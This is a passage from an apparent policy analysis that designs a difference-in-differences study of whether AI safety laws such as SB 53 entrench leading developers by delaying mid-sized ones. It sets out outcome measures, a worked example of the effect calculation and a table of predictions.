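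The vendor study may carry over better. Small vendors lost business partly because their customers feared legal trouble, and a revenue exemption doesn't stop customers from avoiding a developer for that reason. This effect should be weaker under SB 53 because it doesn't make customers responsible for their supplier's compliance, which GDPR often did.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would follow at least three groups: the leading developers, mid-sized developers that a rule covers, and similar developers that it exempts. The basic comparison would be

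effect = (covered after − covered before) − (exempt after − exempt before)

Suppose covered mid-sized developers used to take 10 days to release a finished model and now take 40, while exempt ones went from 10 days to 15. The rule's estimated effect is 30 − 5 = 25 days. The same calculation for the leading developers would show whether the rule delayed them less. If the result were also 25 days, the rule would have delayed both groups equally, though the smaller companies might find the delay harder to survive.

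Market share would be a bad outcome measure for this formula because the groups compete for the same customers. If covered developers lost two points of share to exempt ones, the formula would count both the loss and the gain and give an effect of four points. Researchers could use shares to describe the market, but they should compare the groups on what happens inside each company.

| Outcome | Entrenchment predicts | What would count against it |
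|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance beyond existing practice | A much larger share of AI spending at mid-sized developers | Similar shares, or a trivial cost for both |
| Time from finished model to release | Mid-sized developers slow down more | Leaders slow down as much or more |
| Cancelled models and closures | Records from the time blame compliance | Records blame money, chips or weak demand |
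| Growth near a threshold | Developers cluster just below it | Developers pass it at their usual pace |
| Customers' reasons for switching | They leave exempt or newly covered developers for audited leaders | They mainly mention price and quality |

The hardest problem is the small number of frontier developers. If a rule covers four mid-sized companies and one goes bankrupt, the group shrinks by a quarter, perhaps because of a failed training run rather than the rule. Comparing individual releases would give more data. The same developer might launch 15 models in the EU, Japan and the United States over several years, and differences in the launch dates would show where it waited. Researchers would also need confidential access to budgets and board papers, because a company can easily blame a regulator in public for a product that didn't work.

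The study should include about two years of data from before the rule and five from after it. A week or even a year isn't enough, since most of what the vendor study found faded within seven months. New developers need longer than that to raise money, obtain chips and train a competitive model.

Researchers will learn little about competition from New York's law when it takes effect in January, because it covers nearly the same companies as California's. They would learn more from the FRONTIER Act, which would cover some mid-sized developers that the state laws don't. To measure its effect, they would have to start collecting data on those developers' costs and release dates before Congress passed it, while the developers still had no reason to change their behavior.
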